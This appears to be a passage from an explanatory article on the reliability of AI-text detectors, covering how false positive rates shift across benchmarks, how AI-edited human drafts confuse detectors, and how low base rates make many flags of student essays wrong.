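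Tang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give 5 per cent false positives on one part of GEN, then used the same threshold on human texts from another benchmark, DetectRL-X. The false positive rate was 25 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT, 23 per cent for Lastde++ and 30 per cent for Binoculars. CPD stayed much closer to its target, at 7 per cent in English, but its rate varied by language, from 5 per cent in Chinese to 12 per cent in Spanish. A detector's false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of writing it is tested on, so a school can't assume that the published figure applies to its own students.

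### Human drafts that an AI has edited

Many people now write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. GEN includes human drafts and versions that three open models edited to different degrees. Tang's group selected 936 of these drafts and compared each version with the same set of 936 entirely machine-written texts. In the table, an AUROC below 0.5 means that the human drafts looked more machine-like than the machine-written texts.

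| Detector | Unedited | 20–40% edited | 40–60% edited | 60–80% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Lastde++ | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| CPD | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

With heavy editing, Fast-DetectGPT gave the human draft the more machine-like score in three out of four pairs. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the detector is for. A school that lets students use a chatbot to correct their English, but not to write the essay, would need a detector that identifies who wrote the draft. HART, another benchmark in the study, labels each text by who drafted it and by whether its final wording counts as human or AI. Average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.52 for identifying who wrote the draft and 0.74 for classifying the wording, while CPD had 0.89 and 0.66.

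### How many accusations would be wrong?

Even a detector that performs well in tests can produce many false accusations if most writers are honest. On the RAID benchmark, DivEye caught 93.6 per cent of machine texts at a 5 per cent false positive rate. At those rates, if a university checked 1,000 essays and 100 were machine-written, the detector would catch about 94 of these and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 human essays. About a third of the 139 flagged essays would be by honest students.

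In general, if a share m of the texts is machine-written, the detector catches a share c of those, and the false positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + cm]

If one essay in a hundred were machine-written instead of one in ten, 84 per cent of the flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags also rises if the threshold doesn't suit the texts. On DetectRL-X, Fast-DetectGPT caught 49 per cent of machine texts and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of human ones, so with one machine text in ten, 82 per cent of its flags would be wrong. At that same proportion, a detector that catches 93.6 per cent of machine texts would need a false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent to keep the share of wrong flags below 5 per cent.

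Students also submit more than one essay. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, an honest student who hands in 20 essays has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's plain vocabulary or formulaic style carries over from one essay to the next. Some students would then never be flagged while others would be flagged repeatedly, and each new flag could seem to confirm the last.
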